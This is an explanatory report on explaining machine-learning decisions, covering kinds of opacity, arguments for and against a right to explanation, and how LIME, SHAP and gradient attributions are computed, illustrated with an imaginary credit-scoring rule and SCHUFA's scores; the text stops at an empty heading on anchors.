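# Explaining machine-learning decisions to users and regulators

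## What it means to explain a machine's decision

An explanation of a machine's decision is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why a computer system produced a particular output, such as a refusal of credit, a place in a ranking of job applicants or a warning about a patient. Such accounts became hard to give with the spread of machine learning, in which a computer derives its rule from records of past cases, because the people who run the system may be unable to read that rule. Computer scientists call the attempt to explain these systems' outputs explainable AI. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces technical work on it to papers of 2004 and 2012, and to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021.

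This report uses four terms for the parties involved in a decision. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, such as a loan applicant. The *user* is the person who works with the system's output, such as a loan officer or a doctor. The *provider* builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that makes decisions with it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

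### From past cases to a decision

A lender has records of what each past borrower earned and owed at the time of the loan, and whether they repaid it. Training typically starts with a formula whose weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, are arbitrary. The training procedure uses the formula to make a prediction for every past borrower, compares the predictions with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times until the weights settle. The resulting formula is the model, which turns the same kinds of input into a score for a new applicant. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, similarly describes its scoring as assigning each person to statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. A model trained this way can use any input that was correlated with repayment in the records, even if the input did not cause repayment.

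To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. A sensible choice depends on how much the lender loses when a borrower defaults and how much it forgoes when it rejects a good payer. Two lenders with the same model and different thresholds can treat the same applicant differently, so explaining only the score does not fully explain the decision.

Consider an imaginary lender whose model is a short sum, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

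score = 40 + income − 2 × debt, plus 5 points for two or more years at one address

The lender approves every applicant who scores 60 or above. One applicant has an income of €30,000, debts of €8,000 and one year at the current address.

| Part of the rule | The applicant's figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | same for everyone | 40 |
| Income | 30 | +30 |
| Debt | 8 | −16 |
| Two or more years at one address | one year | 0 |
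| **Score** | | **54** |
| Needed for approval | | 60 |

The lender refuses. The rule is simple on purpose: anyone can check an explanation of this refusal by hand.

Real models are usually far less readable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the largest current language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, or learned weights, and argues that even full access to them may not reveal what led to a given output. Credit models are much smaller, but they can also be hard to interpret. In the example, a thousand euros of debt takes two points off every applicant's score. In a model that combines its inputs, the same debt might take two points off one applicant's score, ten off another's and none off a third's, depending on income, the age of the person's accounts and dozens of other entries. A list of the weights then no longer shows the reasons for a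 decision.

Some real scores are as plain as the example, though. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that runs from 100 to 999 points and, according to SCHUFA, consists of twelve criteria whose points anyone can add up. Jäger (2026) lists them in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*. Having no payment defaults on file adds 264 points, the largest single item. A current mortgage adds 55. Time at the current address adds from 0 to 94 points, with the maximum reached only after twenty years. The maximum points for the twelve criteria total 999. Jäger reports that about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use the new score at first, and that banks would not apply it until 2028.

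### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and complexity

A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out how it gets from inputs to output, so the same model can be opaque to an applicant and clear to the engineer who built it. Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition. Under that definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly everything about the process that bears on whether to believe the result.

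Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity, and many later works repeat her classification. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of the specialist skill needed to read code, and the mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

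In the case of secrecy, the lender knows the formula but will not publish it. Lenders and public bodies usually argue that competitors would copy the system and that applicants would game it. New York City's school officials have used both arguments to keep parents from learning the details of the admissions lottery, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. The two legal scholars think both arguments are weaker than they sound. When a public authority commissions a system, for instance, the contract price already pays for the innovation, so the developer doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs.

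Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are, and they set four conditions for it: the published criteria must be loose proxies for what the decision-maker wants to measure, people must be able to change the relevant facts about themselves, the change must be worth making to them, and it must leave their true eligibility unchanged. An applicant who reads the example lender's formula and pays off debt is not gaming it, because paying off debt makes the applicant a better risk. Delaying a move to gain five points comes closer to gaming.

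Lack of technical knowledge is a different obstacle, because most applicants would not understand a decision any better if they had the source code. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends improving education in computational thinking and having independent experts advise the people affected.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even an expert who can understand each part of a model may be unable to work through the whole, because it has too many nodes and weights. The main remedy in *The Tyranny of Data?* is to use models that people can easily interpret, even if this loses some accuracy. The size of that loss has long been disputed. Cofone and Strandburg hold that it is often small, and that the decision-maker controls how much of this opacity there is by choosing the type of model. If they are right, when a deployer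 says its model is too complex to explain, that complexity is often the result of its own choice.

A machine's decision can be opaque because of secrecy, missing knowledge or complexity, and each needs a different remedy. A court can order a company to reveal a secret formula, but disclosing a model's trillion weights would not make them understandable. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that explanations can help with missing knowledge and complexity, but that secrecy is harder to solve and some parties may not want it solved.

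One organisation can also be opaque in several ways at once. In September 2026 the German news organisations NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA keeps other models alongside its readable score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that some of them are more complex and that one is a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, according to *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). Three weeks later Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that consumers should get information about the older score when it endangers a contract (*Schufa muss transparenter werden*, taz, 2026).

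Müller instead classifies opacity by who lacks the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when only the affected person lacks them, as when a bank could find out the reasons but just tells the customer that the system has decided. It is "standard" when the analysts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" when they could not discover them even with their best efforts. The example lender can be opaque only in the shallow sense, because its whole reason fits on one line. It is less clear whether any credit system in use is deeply opaque, and a bank has an obvious interest in describing shallow opacity as something worse.

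### Transparency, explanation, justification and accountability

People often use these four words interchangeably. *Transparency* means that information about a system, such as its formula, training data and error rates, is open to inspection. An *explanation* connects such information to an output for a particular listener, as in "Your debts took off 16 points and you fell six short." Publishing the formula alone provides only transparency. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision, or the rule behind it, is right. The example lender would have to show that debt predicts default, that the law allows it to count time at an address, and that 60 is a defensible cutoff. *Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for the decision and put it right if their answer is inadequate.

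Müller argues that a customer who asks why a bank turned down their credit card application wants the bank to justify the decision, not just say what caused it. The standard for a good answer rises with the stakes. It is strict and codified in legal decisions and relaxed in much of daily life.

Anyone can look up the points behind SCHUFA's new score, but people still complain about it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. One consumer in Hesse asked, "What has my home to do with my finances?" Another, with more than €300,000 in ready funds and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695. The points table shows how these scores are calculated, but it contains no evidence that people who have moved recently default more often. Even with good evidence of this, it would still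 be an open question whether it is fair to count a move against someone who has always paid.

Other complaints in the vzbv report concern explanation itself. One consumer could not tell which factors had lowered their score or how to raise it, although SCHUFA had published the criteria. The federation chose striking cases and warns that they cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are. Still, they show that a decision can remain unexplained to the people it affects even when the rule is public, and that an explanation may not justify the decision.

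Accountability can also be separated from the other three. A lender might publish its formula and explain every refusal without being accountable to anyone. Conversely, Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public can supervise a decision-maker without being able to follow the model's calculation. Even if a system is thoroughly inscrutable, its deployer can disclose the objective that the designers set, the data they trained it on and the pattern of errors across groups.

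### One decision or the whole system

A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, such as the score of 54. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves overall, for example that each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by two points and each thousand of income raises it by one. For the example lender, every local explanation can be worked out from the global one by simple arithmetic. In a complex model the two can differ. Debt might matter little for most applicants but decide the outcome for one of them, so a true statement about the model overall may mislead that person about their own decision.

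Explanations also differ in where they come from. The example lender has an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, so the calculation itself is the explanation. When nobody can follow the model's calculation, engineers run a separate procedure afterward to produce an account of the output, called a *post-hoc explanation*. The procedure might vary the inputs and record how the score changes, which is roughly how well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP work.

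Because the procedure is separate from the model, its account can be wrong. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model actually does. Suppose a post-hoc procedure named the applicant's short time at the address as the reason for the refusal. This sounds right, because the rule does contain an address bonus and the applicant did miss it. But five more points would have raised the score only to 59, and the lender would still have refused. Someone with the formula could find the mistake in seconds, but a loan officer who had only the explanation would have no way to notice it.

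### Who asks, and what they want to know

A person affected by a decision asks why it was made, whether it is correct and what would change it. A useful answer includes the figures behind the score as well as the factors. If the lender has recorded debts of €8,000 but the applicant owes €5,000, the correct score is 60 and the lender should have approved the application. The applicant can catch this error only if they learn which figure the lender used.

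A user has to decide whether to rely on a particular output in a particular case. A loan officer, for example, may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, and needs to see whether the score already reflects it. The officer also has to defend the outcome to the customer. Müller writes that current work aims to enable people who use an AI system to explain the decisions they made with its help, and that nobody expects the system to explain itself as a person would.

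A regulator mostly asks about patterns. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual position of an auditor in hiring or credit, who can see the inputs, protected attributes such as gender and the resulting ranking, but not the scoring function. The auditor can ask whether, of two people with the same relevant features, the one in a protected group consistently ranks lower, but needs more than a single refusal letter to find out. At the example lender, the address bonus would draw attention because young people tend to move more often than older people, and so would miss the five points more often. A court usually has to judge one decision against a legal standard, so it needs a local explanation and some proof that the explanation is faithful.

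These different needs also reduce the conflict with secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg favour tailoring disclosure to the audience, which could let an oversight body receive details that applicants might use to game the system.

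## Why users and regulators want explanations

Applicants, loan officers and regulators want different things from an explanation, but the case for giving them one usually rests on the same argument. It has four premises:

1. Organisations use models that people cannot read to make decisions that seriously affect others, who often cannot avoid them.
2. Some of these decisions are mistaken or rest on bad grounds, and somebody could correct them or respond to them better.
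3. Nobody can do this well without knowing why the model produced its output.
4. Providing that knowledge costs less than going without it.

If all four are true, organisations should explain such decisions.

The first two premises have plenty of support. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used an opaque, or "black-box", model to look for fraud. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) reports that the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and that the authorities told flagged families to pay back their benefits. The other two premises are more controversial and depend on what people would do with an explanation.

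### Respect, action and evaluation

Some people value explanation for its own sake, out of respect for the affected person's dignity and autonomy. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, trace this to the fear in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, where a bureaucracy decides a man's fate without his input or understanding. They also cite Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people who lose may still accept a proceeding as fair if they are treated with respect. Selbst and Barocas agree that explanation has this value, but they find that it is hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness and gives little guidance about what an explanation should contain.

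Some want explanations that affected people can act on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for explanations: to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a better result in future. Contesting a decision means challenging it as wrong and trying to have it reversed. *Recourse* means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision from the same model.

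Wachter and colleagues propose to serve all three aims with *counterfactual explanations*, which state what change in the inputs would have led to a different decision. The imaginary lender in the previous section could tell its applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been €5,000 instead of €8,000. It could do this without publishing its formula, so counterfactuals partly avoid the problems of secrecy and complexity.

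Selbst and Barocas think counterfactuals are valuable mostly for recourse. The statement about debts tells the applicant how to get approved, and it would expose a wrong debt figure. But it gives no reason why a thousand euros of debt should count twice as much as a thousand euros of income. Someone who wants to contest the rule itself probably needs to know the logic behind it, and Selbst and Barocas note that Wachter and colleagues concede this. They also object that advice on how to pass takes the rule for granted and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects.

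A third reason for wanting explanations is to judge whether a decision rests on acceptable grounds. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted complications from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because the patients with asthma in the hospital records had come to hospital earlier, received faster and more focused treatment, and done better as a result. A hospital that relied on the model might have treated patients with asthma less urgently, removing the cause of their better results. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can spot this problem, but only if they can see what the model has learned.

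A rule that is merely strange is harder to judge. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor could not readily explain why skin cancer matters for pneumonia, but the pattern could still be real, and people use machine learning partly to find patterns they would not have thought of. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas want providers to document how they built the model, including the constraints they worked under and the alternatives they rejected.

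### When people owe each other reasons

People do not explain most of their decisions, because explaining takes time. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) found that society demands explanations from people under three conditions. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker. Knowing about an error must be useful, for example to compensate the victim or prevent a repeat. And there must be some reason to suspect an error, such as a dubious input, a surprising result or a decision-maker with a conflict of interest. These conditions are matters of degree, so weaker evidence of error is enough if the injury is serious and easy to put right.

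United States law requires explanations for some decisions but not others. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. A jury cannot be compelled to explain why it believed a witness, partly because of the fear that public accountability would push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. In medicine, new doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't have to, because they make fewer errors and their time is more valuable.

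Doshi-Velez and colleagues think machines should have to explain some decisions but not others. They think it would be wasteful to make a toaster explain why the bread is ready, but that society might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate loan model in order to check that it does not discriminate. They say an explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases come out differently? An investigator can often find out by experiment, for example by changing only the applicant's race in the inputs and running the model again to see whether the decision changes. This test can miss discrimination because a model can often infer race or age from other data, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let providers collect protected characteristics,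 but only for testing.

### A moral right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanations, whether or not the law grants one. On this account, a demand on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters most in institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid.

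One of Vredenburgh's cases is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of wrongdoing. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants could not have done this, because they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was a good measure. To contest a decision, they need a *normative explanation*, which gives the rule and the reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need a *causal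 explanation* of what tends to produce the result the rule rewards, such as loan repayment.

Vredenburgh admits that simple explanations may be too vague to use, while detailed and personal ones are expensive to produce and hard to understand. The proposed solution is to explain the rule in outline and give people access to free experts, as welfare offices do with caseworkers. An outline can be enough. To detect welfare overpayments, Australia's government used an algorithm that spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

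Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that some decisions are open-ended, meaning that nobody can fix the criteria in advance, and that insisting on reliable and checkable explanations would make these decisions worse. They base duties to explain on legality, fairness and trust instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Vredenburgh's examples show that lack of explanation can do serious harm, but not how often this happens.

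### What each audience needs

Explanations for recourse need different content from explanations for contestation, and other audiences have further requirements. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts system builders, who ask whether a system works as intended, with affected people, who ask whether it treats them fairly. The table summarizes these requirements.

| Who asks | Aim | What the explanation must contain |
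|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Understand the decision | The main factors, how much each counted, and the figures used |
| Affected person | Contest it | All of the above, plus the rule and the reasons for it |
| Affected person | Get a better decision next time | A change that the person can make and that would alter the outcome |
| User | Decide whether to rely on an output | What the model considered, what it left out, and how reliable it is in similar cases |
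| Provider | Find faults in the model | The patterns it has learned, in terms that experts in the field can check |
| Regulator | Judge whether the system is acceptable | How it treats similar people and different groups, and records of why the provider built it that way |
| Court | Judge one decision against the law | Whether a forbidden factor affected the outcome, and evidence that the explanation is faithful |

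Whether someone can make the change an explanation suggests depends on their circumstances. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a mortgage that the bank would grant if the applicant doubled the down payment. Knowing this is little help to most people, though a few could easily raise the money.

### Accuracy instead of understanding

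The third premise of the general argument is that people need to know why a model produced its output. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) disputes this for medicine. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), London argues that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work, so it is unreasonable to ask more of a machine. If hospitals choose an explainable system over a more accurate one, they will miss more diagnoses and order more unnecessary tests. Krishnan (2020) extended London's argument, arguing that users are already justified in believing the output of a sufficiently reliable system, and that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups.

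Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy does not determine the quality of the final decisions, because people make those decisions. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those given a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy. These results count against relying on accuracy alone, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short. He proposes giving AI a supporting role, in which the human can explain the final decision without referring to the model's reasoning.

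Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) write in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which does no good if they will not use it.

Accuracy tests can also miss a model's errors. The flawed model could have passed its tests, because more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. Lenders cannot check whether their refusals were correct, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Even if 95 of every 100 refusals were correct, an applicant would not know whether theirs was one of the other five. Doshi-Velez and colleagues likewise argue that overall performance figures cannot show who was at fault in a particular decision.

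London's argument is strongest where everyone agrees on the goal, such as survival, and researchers can measure whether a system achieves it in practice. It is much weaker for a refused loan, where people also disagree about which grounds for refusal are fair.

### The standard for people and for machines

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their own decisions. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of his debts may believe it and still be wrong. Karlan and Kugelberg likewise object that advocates of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies.

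Requiring the same reasons for a model's decision as for a loan officer's does not hold the model to a higher standard. Requiring a complete account of its calculations would, since nobody asks a loan officer for a record of their brain activity. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, an AI system should have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise a lender could avoid its duty to explain decisions by handing them to a model. Vredenburgh's proposed right to explanation also covers human bureaucracies, which can be just as opaque.

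People and machines still differ in ways that could justify different rules. A doctor who is sued years later can usually give reasons for a decision, though the account may be inaccurate. Nobody can reconstruct an AI system's decision unless its designers arranged to store the inputs and other necessary data, so lawmakers have to decide in advance on any duty to explain. However, an investigator can rerun a stored model as often as they like with one input changed, which is impossible with a loan officer. Vredenburgh concludes that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explanations of algorithms are easy to produce. That follows only if those explanations are also faithful. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather accept the drawbacks of using interpretable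 models.

### Knowledge without control

Even a faithful explanation may change nothing. Ananny and Crawford argued in their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing* that being able to see inside a system is different from being able to govern it. A German consumer can now add up the points in SCHUFA's new score but has no power to change what earns points. Explanations can even reduce the pressure for change. Selbst and Barocas warn that tools that let people adjust inputs and see how the score changes could "placate" them without giving them a true picture of a complex model.

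In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons think the debate about a right to explanation should instead start by asking who has to justify what to whom. They would let the answer determine the form of explanation.

Most advocates can accept all of this, because they claim only that explanation is necessary, not sufficient. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation cannot help someone who has lost their state benefits overturn the decision if there is no appeals process. But an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. The objection also applies less to regulators than to affected people. A regulator that can already fine a company or ban a system may only need to know when to do so, while a refused applicant often lacks both knowledge and power.

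In some cases, making each decision matter less is a better remedy than explaining it. Vredenburgh imagines a society whose government requires banks to use several different credit-scoring models. People there would have less need for a personal explanation of any one decision, because a refusal under one model would not shut them out of credit.

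## How explanations are computed

Most post-hoc methods run the model on altered versions of an application, record how the score changes, and summarize the pattern briefly. LIME and SHAP summarize it as *feature attributions*, which are numbers showing how much each input contributed to the output. Another method produces anchors, which are rules that almost guarantee the outcome, and a fourth produces counterfactual explanations.

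Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, found more than 100 explanation methods in 30 survey articles, but 91% of the methods appeared in fewer than ten of the articles. LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, are among those that appeared in ten or more. Language models can also write reasons in ordinary prose, but they use a very different process.

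The imaginary lender's rule is simple enough to understand without these methods, so anyone can check what they produce for its applicant, who has an income of €30,000, debts of €8,000 and one year at the address, and who scored 54 when approval needed 60. Good results here do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals can all be uninformative when the model is complex.

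### LIME

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a model may behave simply near one case even if its overall behaviour is too complicated to summarise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data, often several thousand.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
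3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, and π measures how close each copy is to the applicant. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, counting close copies more heavily. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues forbid any formula with more than K terms, where the person running LIME picks K.

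The example lender's rule is linear, so a direct fit recovers it: one point for each extra thousand of income, minus two for each extra thousand of debt, and five for the address. These coefficients show the applicant how the score responds to each input. But they don't explain the refusal, because they include neither the applicant's own figures nor the threshold of 60.

For data in tables, the standard software uses a less direct method. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses it mathematically. By default, the software divides each numerical input into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training cases. To make an altered copy, it picks a range at random for each input and then a value inside that range. The linear formula uses only whether each value lies in the same range as the applicant's. The applicant might see a line such as "income between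 €28,000 and €34,000: −4". If people in that range earn €32,000 on average and all applicants average €35,000, the other three quarters must average €36,000. People in the range therefore earn €4,000 less on average than the others, which lowers the score by about four points.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, the numbers LIME assigns to inputs are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that inputs the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. They also found that people whose inputs fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, while a person just across a boundary can get a completely different one. With decision trees and similar models, LIME produces artefacts that may mislead.

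LIME also works on text and images, by deleting words or greying out patches of the image. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies it to a spam filter and the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The filter gave the comment a 99% probability of being spam. In the altered versions that Molnar prints, the probability stayed at 99% whenever "channel!" was present and fell to 17% whenever it was missing, so LIME gave that word a large weight and the other words it listed a weight of zero.

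The most difficult setting is how quickly the weights fall with distance. The Python software sets this with a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the table, and Molnar knows of no justification for the 0.75. Changing the width can turn an input's effect from positive to negative. Molnar's best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, and he adds that repeating the sampling alone can change the explanation. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the applicant, no linear formula will be faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can at least measure how well the formula fits the model's outputs and could show users this figure with the explanation.

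### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the applicant's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, the *baseline*.

SHAP divides the difference between a loan applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. It starts with the average, which is the expected score when nothing is known about the applicant, then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. That change can depend on which inputs were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

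Suppose another lender adds 8 points to the score of applicants with both a permanent job and a savings account. An applicant with both therefore scores 8 points more than a reference person with neither. If the lender learns about the job first, the score does not change, and the savings account then adds 8. In the opposite order, the job adds the 8 points. Each input adds 0 in one order and 8 in the other, so each is credited with the average, 4 points.

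The general formula for the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the attribution, and p is the number of inputs.
- S is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. Σ means adding up the results for all such groups.
- v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the baseline. S ∪ {i} is the same group with i added, so the last bracket is the change in score when i joins.
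- An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers down to one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs, both fractions are one half, and the job's share of the bonus is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (8 − 0) = 4.

The lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* work through an example with humidity, temperature and wind speed as inputs. A model predicts 2,573 bicycle rentals for one day, compared with an average of 4,515. Learning the humidity raises the prediction by 120 if no other input is known and by 91 if only wind speed is known. It lowers the prediction by 27 if only temperature is known and by 50 if both temperature and wind speed are known. Humidity's contribution is the weighted sum of these four changes, +34, with weights of 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6 in that order. Temperature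 contributes −1,654 and wind speed −322, so the three contributions add up to −1,942, the difference between the prediction and the average.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has all three of the following properties. First, the attributions add up exactly to the gap. Second, an absent input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. They found that LIME's usual settings violate the first or third property.

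For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to each coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In the lender example, the baseline is all applicants. Their average income is €35,000, their average debts are €6,000, and half of them have spent two years at their address. Including the 40 points that everyone starts with, their average score is 40 + 35 − 12 + 2.5 = 65.5.

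| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 35 | 1 × (30 − 35) | −5 |
| Debt (thousands) | 8 | 6 | −2 × (8 − 6) | −4 |
| Two years at one address | 0 | 0.5 | 5 × (0 − 0.5) | −2.5 |
| **Total** | | | 54 − 65.5 | **−11.5** |

The applicant learns that all three inputs pulled the score below average, and that income did so the most. This fully explains why they scored 11.5 points less than the average applicant, but they were refused for being six points short of 60. If they took income to be the main problem and raised it to the average, they would score 59 and the lender would refuse them again. The address figure also understates what they could gain. Staying at the same address for two years would add 5 points, twice what the attribution suggests, because half of the baseline applicants already have the bonus.

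Molnar similarly warns in another chapter, *Shapley Values*, that these numbers cannot be used to predict how the output would change if an input changed. In the 8-point bonus example, an applicant who lost the permanent job would lose all 8 points, although the job's attribution was 4.

Whoever runs SHAP has to choose the baseline, and there is no obvious default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) reports that people often use the whole training sample, a random part of it or a few typical cases, because these are representative or quick to compute. Hentschel argues that they should instead choose a baseline that fits the question they want to answer. Explaining why a score differs from the typical one requires a baseline of cases with typical scores,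 while someone who asks why an application failed could use cases that score close to the threshold.

Molnar shows that the choice of comparison group can change an explanation, using a model that predicts the sex of penguins. The model gave one male a 21% probability of being female. When the penguin was compared with penguins of all species, its bill length was the strongest evidence that it was female, though most of its other features suggested it was male. When it was compared only with its own species, its body weight was the main reason for the low probability.

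The analyst must also decide how to fill in the inputs that the lender has not "learned" yet. The calculation above draws them from all applicants, regardless of their other details. When inputs are correlated, this can create implausible applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and enormous debts. The alternative is to draw only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known. This requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls intractable except in special cases. This method can also give a share to an input that the model never uses, if that input is correlated with one it does use. For some models with perfectly correlated inputs, the two methods can give values that differ by any factor, so a report of "the Shapley value" means little unless it specifies which method the analyst used.

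Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of groups doubles with each input. Three inputs form eight groups, and thirty form more than a billion. Software therefore usually evaluates only a sample of the groups. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for any kind of model, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley values. Because the sample is random, two analyses of the same applicant can differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces such differences to the random choice of groups and baseline cases, and to randomness in training the model.

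### Gradients and saliency maps

Someone with access to a model's internal calculations can often compute the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input rises slightly. For the example lender, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt, the same as LIME's direct fit. The address has no gradient because it is a yes-or-no entry and cannot rise slightly.

Gradients are more common for images, where every pixel is an input. A *saliency map* colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. This shows a doctor which parts of a scan the output is most sensitive to, but not what the model detected there. Günther and colleagues note that these maps are often noisy for ordinary image models and tend to be more readable for models trained to withstand small changes to their inputs.

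A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual case. As with SHAP, the results sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual case and the baseline, and someone has to choose the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may just be the one that differs most from the chosen baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a case in which two common baselines, zero and the average, gave effects with opposite signs for most inputs.

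### Anchors

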